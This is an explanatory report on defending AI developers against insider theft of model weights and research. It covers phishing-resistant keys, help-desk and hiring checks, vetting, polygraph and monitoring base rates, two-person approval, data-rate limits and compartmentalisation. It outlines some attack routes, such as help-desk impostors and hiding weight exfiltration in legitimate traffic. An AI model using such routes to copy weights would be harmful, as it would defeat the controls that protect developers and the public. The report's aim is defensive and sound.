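In the attack on Cloudflare, the phishing page immediately forwarded each password to the attackers and then asked for a one-time code. Cloudflare's staff did not use these codes, because every application required a hardware key. According to the company's logs, the attackers tried to log in with the correct passwords but could not get past the hardware key requirement.

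Those logs are better evidence than the difference between the two companies. Twilio does not say which second check its staff used. It does cite researchers who found that the wider campaign collected one-time passwords, and it gave all employees FIDO2 keys afterwards. The companies also reacted at different speeds. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the messages within about a minute, and two minutes later the company had confirmed that its devices were blocking the page. Attackers remained active at Twilio until 9 August, weeks after the first messages. Quick reporting probably limited the attack on Cloudflare, but only the key can explain why correct passwords did not work.

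Cloudflare sells some of the software it credits, so it had a commercial reason to publish its account. But it also admits that its staff fell for the messages and that its software did not block the page before some employees had clicked.

Three of the 76 known recipients, about 4 per cent, gave away their passwords. If training had halved each person's chance of doing so, attackers writing to 76 people would still have had a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one password. Where login also requires a hardware key, attackers cannot log in with passwords alone, even if they collect all 76.

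### How attackers get around a key

A security key does not protect an employee who installs malicious software. The attackers who targeted Cloudflare had prepared for this. After asking for the login code, their phishing page offered a remote-control program, but none of the employees got that far.

Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) tested passkeys directly in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, building two attacks. In one, a corrupted device created secret numbers that the attacker already knew. In the other, the researchers changed the list of certificates that the victim's browser trusted, so that it accepted a fake site as genuine. Both attacks require far more than a convincing email, because the attacker must first tamper with the victim's device or browser. The researchers conclude that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". They did not measure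 how often such attacks happen.

Some passkeys copy their secret numbers to an employee's other devices through a cloud service. This helps if she loses a phone, but it makes the security of her work login depend partly on that service. NIST does not allow such passkeys at its highest level of assurance, which requires secret numbers that cannot leave the hardware. An AI company could reasonably require separate hardware keys for the few people who can copy model weights and let other staff use passkeys.

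Once an employee has logged in, malicious software on her computer can also copy the session cookie that marks her browser as logged in. Attackers can also exploit the access that business programs have to each other's data. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, a group active in the first half of 2025 phoned employees and persuaded them to authorise attacker-controlled versions of ordinary business software. An employee can grant this access on the genuine site after logging in properly with her key.

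Preventing this takes other controls. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, recommends requiring an administrator to approve every new application and allowing only company-managed devices to reach sensitive systems. It also advises companies to stop accepting text messages, phone calls, emails and simple phone prompts as login checks. If a company keeps text-message codes as a fallback, an attacker can use a fake page to tell staff that their key isn't working and ask for a code instead. A company should also require an existing key before anyone can register a new one, because otherwise an attacker with a stolen password could add their own.

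Attackers seem to be moving from email to the telephone. They got in by voice phishing in 11 per cent of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and by email phishing in 6 per cent (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Kutscher attributes the decline of email phishing to better automated defences in general, so the figures do not show that passkeys caused it. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found that attackers first gained access through phishing in 40 per cent of its 2025 incidents. The two companies have different clients and may count phishing differently, so neither company's figures show how likely an AI developer is to face each kind of attack.

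### Checks at the help desk

An attacker can get around a hardware key by calling the help desk as its owner, saying the key is lost and persuading staff to register a new one. The attacker then has a phishing-resistant login to somebody else's account. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned in May that attackers had persuaded support staff to reset second login checks or register devices that the attackers controlled.

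Mandiant advises help desks to call the employee back on a known number before any reset, and not to accept details such as a social security number as proof of identity. When the risk is high, it also recommends a live video call, in which the employee holds an official identity document next to her face, and approval from her manager through a separate channel. If video is impossible, she may have to come in person. If a caller claims to work for a supplier, the help desk should end the call and contact the company's usual account manager at that supplier.

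With a call-back, an impostor must also gain control of the employee's phone number. Thieves sometimes do this by tricking a mobile operator into moving the number to another SIM card. A more ordinary problem is that an employee who has lost her phone can't answer the call. In a Google experiment that Thomas and Moscicki describe, 38 per cent of users did not have access to their phone when asked for it. A second key, registered in advance and kept at home or in the office, would let many employees log in again without asking for a reset.

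Video is less reliable proof of identity now that AI can imitate a face, and a familiar voice is even weaker proof. NIST forbids voice comparison to verify identity at login. For staff with access to model weights or core research, resetting a login in person is safer, and many of them already work near an office.

These recommendations come from official guidance or from people who investigate break-ins. Neither Mandiant nor the Canadian agency reports how many impostors each check stops. A company could find out for its own help desk by having testers call to ask for resets and counting how many requests are granted.

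The same rule can protect payments. If a message in the chief executive's name asks for an urgent transfer, or a supplier announces a new bank account, the accounts department should call a number already on file, never the one in the message. As with resets, the rule is based on how the fraud works, not on a measured success rate. The rule protects money more than research, but a false invoice can also be a pretext for getting a supplier's contract or contact details.

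### Checks on remote hires

Login checks don't stop an impostor whom the company has hired, because the company itself gives him an account and a key. North Korean IT workers have got jobs as impostors. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time before anyone noticed an intruder was 14 days overall but 122 days for cases involving such workers, according to Kutscher.

When an applicant uses a stolen but real identity, as happened at KnowBe4, a background check cannot expose them unless the employer also checks that their face matches the identity. The employer can ask the applicant to show a passport during a live video call, check the document, and compare its photograph with the person on the screen. Software can alter a video image, so the employer should repeat the comparison in person before granting any access.

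Handing over the laptop in person is a good opportunity to check a new employee's identity. If the employee has to collect it at an office and show the same passport, a worker abroad cannot have it posted to an accomplice. He could still send the accomplice to the office, so the person handing over the laptop needs a picture from the interviews to compare, and the manager should check that the same person appears in later meetings. Somebody who lives far away will need a day to travel.

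The same checks should apply to contractors, since an agency may have hired them without meeting them. The case for document checks and in-person collection rests on how known frauds worked, not on trials comparing employers with and without these measures. The case for in-person collection is still strong, because the fraud depends on nobody from the company ever meeting the worker.

Hiring checks of this kind would not expose an applicant who uses her own name and intends to pass on what she learns. No login or identity check can stop a genuine employee who has agreed to help an outsider. Ahmad Abouammo used his own staff access to look up Twitter users for Saudi Arabia, and requiring a hardware key would not have stopped him. A recruited engineer can answer the help desk's call-back, show a valid passport and log in with her own key before copying a training recipe.

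## Vetting, monitoring and support for employees

A company can vet people before giving them access, monitor what they do with that access, and treat them well enough that fewer of them want to harm it. AI companies are hiring people to do the first two jobs. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that Revelio Labs, which collects recruitment data, counted 33 insider-threat roles at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine. OpenAI wants a senior investigator with eight years' experience, a US security clearance and skill with behaviour-analytics software, and offers base pay of $230,400 to $500,000.

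### What a background check can find

The commercial checks that most technology companies use typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. They can expose an invented job or a hidden fraud conviction, but they will not show that an applicant owes a casino $200,000, or that the consultant she has dinner with every month works for an intelligence service.

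Investigators for a US government clearance also look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Applicants fill in long forms, and a false answer can have legal consequences, so hiding a foreign contact is risky even if the investigators never find it.

Even a thorough investigation mostly covers the past, and almost none of the spies in Project Slammer had thought of spying when they applied. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. In the report that Mint carried, Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that companies which verify a person's identity once and then trust them can miss threats that develop later.

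It is hard to tell how many spies security vetting keeps out. Known spying is very rare among Americans with clearances, but it would be rare even without vetting if hardly anyone wanted to spy.

### Polygraphs

A polygraph records a person's heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner uses the recordings to judge whether the person is lying. Both a liar's fear of being caught and an honest person's fear of not being believed affect these responses.

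Aldrich Ames passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was working for Moscow, and Ana Montes passed one at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1994, roughly a decade after she began spying for Cuba. Both held security clearances throughout. These two cases don't show how often polygraphs fail, because the public rarely hears about spies caught or deterred by the test.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the research for the US Department of Energy, which was using polygraphs to screen staff at its laboratories. The council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, in all of which examiners asked about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening questions are vaguer. An employee might be asked, for example, whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and a physicist who once complained to her husband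 about a failed experiment may not know whether the honest answer is yes. The council concluded that polygraphs can detect lies about specific incidents at rates well above chance, but are almost certainly less accurate in screening.

The council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed that if one spy and one loyal employee were picked at random, the spy would look more deceptive on the test 90 per cent of the time. This is better accuracy than the research supports. The agency can make the test easy to fail, which catches most spies, or hard to fail, which spares most loyal staff.

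| | Easy to fail | Hard to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

If the test is easy to fail, 1,606 people fail it, and only about one in 200 of them is a spy. An agency that dismissed them all would lose 16 per cent of its staff and still employ two of the ten spies. If the test is hard to fail, it misses eight of the ten. It still classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly, but an agency that trusted everyone without testing them would be right about 99.9 per cent of them.

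Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, but they usually have a more accurate second test for patients who test positive. The council found no such test for spies. It advised agencies that keep the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never to dismiss someone.

The council did think polygraphs had some use in deterring violations and getting people to admit to them. Both uses depend on people believing the test works, whether or not it does. The men in Project Slammer seem to have believed it, since the polygraph was the only security procedure they considered a real obstacle. But managers who believe in the test may also relax other precautions, and a foreign service can train its agents to beat it.

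A private AI company in the United States could not use polygraphs for routine screening, because federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. The law exempts government agencies. Before it passed, wrongly failed tests harmed an estimated 400,000 workers a year, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002).

### Why AI companies cannot vet like a government

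An AI company can ask an applicant about debts and foreign contacts, but it can't check the answers against intelligence files. If the FBI knows that an applicant's business partner recruits for a foreign government, that information is probably classified, and a company without cleared staff and facilities normally can't receive it.

Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to close this gap. The government could give formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or carry out only parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services. They also point to a proposal in the US defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2026 on security requirements for companies that supply AI to the Department of Defense. Questions about enforcement and the protection of trade secrets remain open.

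Experts consulted on AI security ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness, but did not place them among the ten most important areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards only at security levels 4 and 5, which are meant to stop attacks by states. They warn that companies may need government help to introduce some of the measures at these levels.

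Some help may now be coming. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one possible form. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that companies match the depth of vetting to the harm that a person's access could cause:

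| Access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Check of legal status and government lists |
| Staff who use unreleased models or test models for dangerous weapons or hacking skills | Review of contacts, travel and business ties with certain countries |
| The few who could copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, review of finances and foreign influence, and continuing checks |

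This grading suits weights better than algorithmic insights, because hundreds of people may know a valuable training recipe and most of them would get only the lighter checks. A company would have to investigate much of its research staff to protect its insights in the same way.

State privacy law also makes vetting harder. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California. If an employer there hires an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on an applicant, the employer must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counter-intelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

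Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the state rules for a narrow set of jobs. Either change would make it harder for applicants to correct mistakes. Someone who shares a name with a suspect might lose a job offer without learning why.

### Screening by nationality

Some American politicians and officials want to exclude citizens of rival states, above all China, from sensitive research. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the energy secretary to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the US national laboratories, as IANS reports in *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026). They cited more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year, and China's National Intelligence Law, which requires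 citizens to support state intelligence work. They have also introduced the GATE Act, a bill to limit such access. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, wants mandatory background checks at AI companies and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

These proposals have a sound argument behind them. A government usually has more power over its own citizens than over other people, especially if their parents or siblings still live in the country. Nationality is also much easier to check than debts or secret contacts. However, the number of visits to a laboratory shows only how many people had access, not whether they stole anything.

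Suppose 1,000 of a company's 5,000 employees are citizens of a rival state, and four of the company's five spies are among them. Those citizens would be 16 times as likely as their colleagues to be spies. Dismissing all 1,000 would remove four spies and 996 loyal employees, and the rival state could then recruit among the 4,000 who remained. All 209 spies in Herbig's study were US citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals would not have stopped any of them.

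AI companies would struggle to cope with this loss of staff. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. A ban on foreign nationals would affect fewer than 70 per cent, because some of these researchers have since become US citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. But many come from China, the country that such a ban would target. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences including NeurIPS 2024, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China. China also has its own programmes to recruit these researchers, so a ban meant to protect expertise could end up giving it to China.

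The China Initiative shows some of the harms of concentrating on one country. The US Department of Justice started the programme in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *Caught in the Crossfire* that in practice it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin over matters such as undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. It openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against about two dozen. One of them was Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all charges against him a year later. The department stopped using the programme's name in early 2022.

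Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Even so, 89 per cent said they wanted to contribute to US leadership in science.

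These percentages are probably too high for scientists of Chinese origin as a whole. The survey did not use a random sample, and Xie and colleagues say its likely biases exaggerate the programme's effect. Respondents who felt unsafe also blamed anti-Asian hatred (65 per cent) almost as often as government investigations (67 per cent). But two other surveys found similar levels of fear.

Far fewer people actually left. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to trace scientists who moved back to China. By 2018, before the programme could have had much effect, junior researchers were already returning at four to five times the rate of 2005–2010. By 2021 the figure was five to six times in most fields. The programme may have caused some of this further rise, but China was also offering more money and prestige.

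Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, was one of those who returned, and he now heads an AI institute at Peking University. A widely shared article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending scientists like Zhu home.

US federal law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but export rules sometimes require them to treat foreign staff differently. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country and may require a licence. The government's policy is to refuse licences for sharing military technical data with Chinese citizens. Just Security therefore expects that companies will have to keep some employees away from tests designed to make a model produce information about weapons.

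The government can also extend these rules suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

Just Security proposes judging most cases by a person's contacts and conduct rather than nationality. This would take more work than checking nationality, but it would also cover an American secretly paid from abroad.

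### How behaviour analytics works

Behaviour analytics looks for signs of disloyalty after a company has hired someone. The process has four steps:

1. The company collects records of what employees do, such as when they log in, which files they open and where they send data.
2. Software learns a baseline, meaning what is normal for each person and for others in the same job. An engineer might usually open 20 documents a day, nearly all from her own project.
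3. The software scores departures from the baseline. If the engineer opens 900 documents from another team's project one night, her score rises and the security team receives an alert.
4. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation. The engineer may have changed teams or be preparing for an audit. If the analyst finds none, the company opens an investigation, usually together with its lawyers and personnel department, and may interview her.

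Behaviour analytics works best at detecting sudden changes in an employee's activity. A new employee has no baseline for comparison, and someone who steals slowly enough can make the theft part of their baseline. Linwei Ding's uploads at Google averaged only about three files a day, and his job gave him a reason to open the documents. AI agents that open thousands of files for an employee will probably make normal activity harder to define.

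The software can also detect only activity that leaves a record, so it can't detect an engineer explaining a training recipe over dinner, or a hidden recorder like the one OpenAI's staff found by checking the room.

### Why most alerts concern loyal staff

Monitoring has the same problem as the polygraph, because disloyal employees are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of them disloyal, and its software flags 80 per cent of the disloyal employees and 1 per cent of the loyal ones. It would flag four disloyal employees and about 50 loyal ones.

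- Disloyal employees flagged: 0.80 × 5 = 4
- Loyal employees flagged: 0.01 × 4,995 ≈ 50

The company has to look into about 54 people, and only four of them, or 7 per cent, are disloyal. The next table shows how these figures change under different assumptions.

| Disloyal employees | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Disloyal people flagged | Loyal people flagged | Share of flagged people who are disloyal |
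|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 1% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |

Perfect detection hardly improves the result, while cutting false alarms to a tenth makes a large difference. A company choosing between two products should therefore ask first about the false alarm rate and the period it covers. If 1 per cent of loyal employees set off an alert each month, independently of earlier months, about 11 per cent of them (1 − 0.99^12), or about 570 people, will do so at least once in a year.

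Even so, 54 alerts are manageable. With the National Research Council's easy-to-fail polygraph, a company of this size would have had to investigate about 800 people to catch the same four. Analysts also have a better second test than polygraph examiners do, because they can check whether a file left the company, where it went and whether the employee had a reason to send it. This helps only if they make those checks instead of taking the employee's word, as Google first did with Ding.

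The rates of 80 and 1 per cent are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Companies rarely publish how their monitoring performs on their own staff. They also don't know how many disloyal employees it has missed, so they can't calculate a detection rate. Among the known cases, KnowBe4 caught its false employee within a day, while Google took well over a year to notice Ding. But KnowBe4 was looking at malicious software, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than an engineer's use of a document he is allowed to read.

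Most published accuracy figures for insider-threat detection software come from artificial data. The CERT Division, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, produced the best-known datasets by generating the computer records of an invented company and inserting the actions of fictional insiders. Researchers can score their software exactly because they know who is guilty. But real employees behave less regularly than simulated ones, and real thieves don't follow a scripted scenario.

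Some of these datasets also contain far too many insiders. One widely used version has 70 among 1,000 employees. Software that detects 80 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of loyal employees would flag 56 insiders and about nine loyal employees, so 86 per cent of its alerts would be correct. In the company with five disloyal people among 5,000, only 7 per cent of the same software's alerts would be correct.

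An AI company could get better evidence by testing its own monitoring. It could ask a few trusted employees to copy harmless marked files, some quickly and some over several months, without telling the monitoring team. The share of copies the team noticed would give a rough detection rate, and the team's ordinary alerts would show how often the software flags innocent people.

The law also limits how employers can monitor staff. In the European Union, where several American AI companies have offices, employers need a legal basis for monitoring and have to keep it proportionate. This favours closely monitoring the systems that hold model weights and core research over recording everything employees do.

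### Support from the employer

Vetting and monitoring are meant to stop people who are willing to do harm, but a company may also be able to reduce the number of such people. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) examined whether insiders cause less harm where employees feel supported, meaning that they think the organisation values their work, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly. Most of the team worked at the CERT Division or elsewhere in the same institute.

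They first rated three cases in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately caused harm. They rated all three insiders as feeling unsupported and two as having little commitment to their jobs. Only one got on badly with colleagues, so a manager who watched only for that sign would have missed the other two.

Moore and colleagues then surveyed people who worked on insider threats and received usable responses from 23 organisations, one from each. Respondents estimated how supported employees felt and how often staff committed misconduct such as theft or sabotage by computer. Each extra point of support on a five-point scale was associated with about one point less misconduct. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 2.7 points, so some relationship is likely among these organisations, but its strength is very uncertain. The link with fairness alone was weaker.

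This is weak evidence that support prevents espionage. The same person guessed both figures for each organisation, so someone who disliked their employer may have rated it badly on both. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since an organisation that has suffered a theft may impose stricter rules that make staff feel distrusted. Moore and colleagues say their results cannot be generalised to other organisations. The questions also covered ordinary misconduct, such as plagiarising a colleague, which may have little to do with selling secrets to a foreign state.

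They also simulated an organisation with about 1,000 employees. The simulation produced six insider incidents in 20 years, and half as many when employees became dissatisfied less often and recovered more quickly. But it assumed that incidents come from disgruntled employees, so it was bound to produce fewer incidents when there were fewer such employees, and the result illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

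The theory does fit other evidence. In the critical-path model, a clumsy response by managers can push a troubled employee closer to a hostile act. *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (2018) adds that if an organisation removes an offender but keeps the bad management that provoked him, others may do the same.

Support can address only some motives. Fewer than a third of the most recent spies in Herbig's study were disgruntled, so better management alone would probably not have stopped most of them. Help with debts might have deterred some of those who needed money, but a considerate boss is unlikely to change the mind of an employee who spies out of conviction. Support also does little against a placed insider, who joined on someone else's instructions.

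Supporting employees is still worth trying because it has other benefits. Moore and colleagues discuss measures such as flexible hours, competitive pay, help with personal problems and supervisors who attend to staff needs. Earlier research links such treatment to better performance and lower turnover. An AI company that keeps its researchers longer also has fewer former employees who take its methods to competitors.

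Support and monitoring can work against each other. Moore and colleagues warn that too much surveillance and punishment can alienate staff and make the threat worse. False alarms are also risky, because a loyal engineer may start to resent her employer if she learns that it suspected her of spying. Analysts can limit the damage by checking the records before they question anyone, and by telling her manager only if they find something. If they have to interview her and she turns out to be innocent, they should tell her promptly that the case is closed.

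## Limiting what one employee can reach

Vetting, training and good management can make an employee less likely to help an outsider. If one does anyway, the damage depends on what that person can reach. A company can limit this by giving fewer people access to the model weights, requiring a second person's approval, slowing the flow of data out of its servers, and dividing up its research so that nobody knows all of it.

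### Fewer people with access to weights

Most staff who work with a model need its answers but not the file containing its weights. At level 3, the first level at which its defences cover insiders, RAND recommends that even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. That software should offer only simple functions and contain as little outside code as possible, since an insider might misuse anything extra.

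Removing access helps against bribery, blackmail and deception alike, because an engineer can't hand over a file she can't open. If each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a leak, as in the earlier calculation, cutting the number of people with access from 300 to 20 lowers the yearly risk of a leak from 26 to 2 per cent.

The official list of people with access can be misleadingly short. An administrator who runs the servers may be able to add himself to it, and a researcher may still have an old copy of the weights. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic counts the expansion of limited legitimate access among six main routes of attack. A foreign intelligence service that obtains a short list also learns exactly whom to approach.

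RAND's experts disagreed about how far to limit the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Software that prevents copying makes the dispute less important, because it lets researchers work with the weights without being able to take them.

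### Approval by a second person

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires after a limited time. An outsider who has recruited one engineer, or stolen one engineer's login, still needs the second person's approval.

If any one of 20 people could take the weights alone, the yearly risk would be 2 per cent under the same assumptions. Requiring a second person's approval could cut that to about 0.02 per cent, because two of the 20 would have to be disloyal. But this assumes that approvers examine every request properly. If they approve half of the improper ones, the risk falls only to about 1 per cent.

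A recruited engineer who has real work to do on the weights can also make a proper request for access and then start copying them. The second person approves her reason but doesn't see what she does next. A company therefore has to combine approval with software that prevents copying, or have somebody watch the session.

At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include two-person access to the most sensitive insights. This protects documents better than knowledge, because once two researchers have read a training recipe together, either can explain it to an outsider alone.

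### Limits on how fast data can leave

Model weights are large, so a company can also slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold them. This works equally well against employees and hackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes such limits. If someone starts to use an unusual amount of bandwidth, security systems can block the traffic. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte takes about 93 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

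Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025. It expected to lower them until even an attacker who controlled much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

RAND recommends building such limits into hardware at level 4, so that someone who has taken over the software can't remove them. Its experts had a heated debate about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

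Legitimate traffic may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a developer's servers send customers 10 million tokens per second, which is 320 megabits per second at about four bytes per token. A thief who could hide the weights in just 1 per cent of this traffic would need about 29 days to copy a terabyte. A limit on outgoing data can be much tighter on servers that don't answer customers, such as those that store unreleased models.

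An employee might also get around the limits by carrying a drive out of a data centre or using a connection that the company has exempted. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its remaining tasks. The limits do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, which fit in far smaller files.

### Dividing up research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting insights, and illustrate it with a fictional company where one team has developed a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different training data.

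| Level | How the company divides its research | What happens when Dr Chen asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It doesn't | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| 3 | Compartments have codewords, lists of authorised people and their own confidentiality agreements | An authorised colleague writes a summary without the techniques, and the transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between the two teams |
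| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | Two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her |
| 5 | Compartments have separate buildings, networks and suppliers, and nobody works in two of the most sensitive ones | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so an administrative office passes on her question, a security officer checks the answer and staff deliver it on a removable drive |

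At level 2, the boundaries depend on managers' discipline, so an employee who ignores a boundary may meet no technical obstacle. From level 3, the company's systems enforce the boundaries, and an insider who collects material from several compartments leaves a trail of unusual requests. At level 4, even a spy placed by a foreign state should be able to reach only one area of research.

Dividing research makes leaks smaller but not necessarily rarer. Suppose 300 researchers all know ten valuable methods, and each researcher has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 26 per cent, and a single leak could reveal all ten methods. If the company splits the researchers into ten groups of 30 that know one method each, the chance of a leak is still 26 per cent. But a leak would normally reveal only one method, and each method would have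 a 3 per cent chance of being leaked.

Employees can carry information between compartments by talking at lunch or changing teams. A summary can also reveal too much, because the main idea behind a valuable method may fit in a sentence. A newer weakness is that an AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show an employee material from a compartment she isn't allowed to enter. Developers that store most of their code in a single shared repository, as OpenAI reportedly does, have more work to do to compartmentalise it than those that already keep it separate.

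Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine these divisions with increasingly strict rules for staff. At level 3, the company sets up an insider programme to screen new employees in sensitive roles, analyse staff behaviour and randomly check desks and devices. It also bans personal devices from AI research and allows removable drives only as a monitored exception.

At level 4, staff with access to insights need approval for foreign travel, and those with access to the most sensitive ones must also disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. People with powerful access must take holidays, so that a stand-in has a chance to notice misuse. The company also gives different groups slightly different versions of a training recipe, so that if one version turns up elsewhere, it knows which group that version came from.

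At level 5, only people cleared under a single country's system can work on certain insights, and they can't do so from home. They may have to live at or near the site. Under these rules, a developer in the United States would lose many of the same researchers as it would under a ban on foreign nationals.

### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's two-person approval and data-rate limits are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it introduced in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. The security safeguards are meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights, including organised criminals, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. But on 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders". Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

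Anthropic calls insiders "sophisticated", whatever their skill, if they have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. Under ASL-3, Anthropic therefore promises protection against an accountant bribed by a competitor, but not against an engineer who works with the weights. Two-person approval does apply to that engineer and may stop her, but Anthropic does not promise that it will.

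Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One danger behind ASL-3 is that many people might use an unrestricted model to make weapons, such as biological weapons. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, than through theft of the model's weights. It adds that the employees who could steal the weights are relatively few, so they hardly change this risk.

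That argument is reasonable for large numbers of people misusing a model, but much weaker for a state that wants the weights for itself, because such a state needs only one of those few employees. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the promise to stop corporate espionage teams, which would have good reason to approach an engineer with access. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes both that the company meets its own standard and that the exclusion settles the matter.

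Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will not weaken its ASL-3 protections. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the company also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders.

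The strictest rule about insiders appears only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It says that, at the same threshold, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not do much to cause a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, still only recommends these restrictions, so Anthropic's plan for powerful insiders is mainly to watch them.

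### Evidence from other fields

The evidence for these limits has to come from fields that have used them for longer, because nobody has tested them in a trial at an AI company. The US military requires two authorised people to be present whenever a nuclear weapon is handled, and each must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Banks have one employee make a trade or payment and another check it. At Barings, Nick Leeson did both jobs in the Singapore office, which let him hide his losses until they ruined the bank in 1995.

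These cases support having a second person check what an employee does, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. People can notice that a weapon is missing, and a bank can check its accounts against another bank's. When somebody copies weights or remembers a training recipe, the original is still there, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft.

The US National Security Agency is a closer comparison, because it also protects information. After the contractor Edward Snowden took a huge number of secret documents in 2013, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators and said he planned to cut their number by about 90 per cent. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. Even an agency with a strong motive and a large budget found it hard to take access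 away from people who were using it.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected failures of this kind and warned organisations not to assume that staff follow security rules or that insiders always act alone. For example, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, so having a second guard present did not protect her. In one database they cite, about 10 per cent of the crimes involved several insiders. A two-person rule might have stopped many of the others, though some of the culprits might have found an accomplice if they had needed one.

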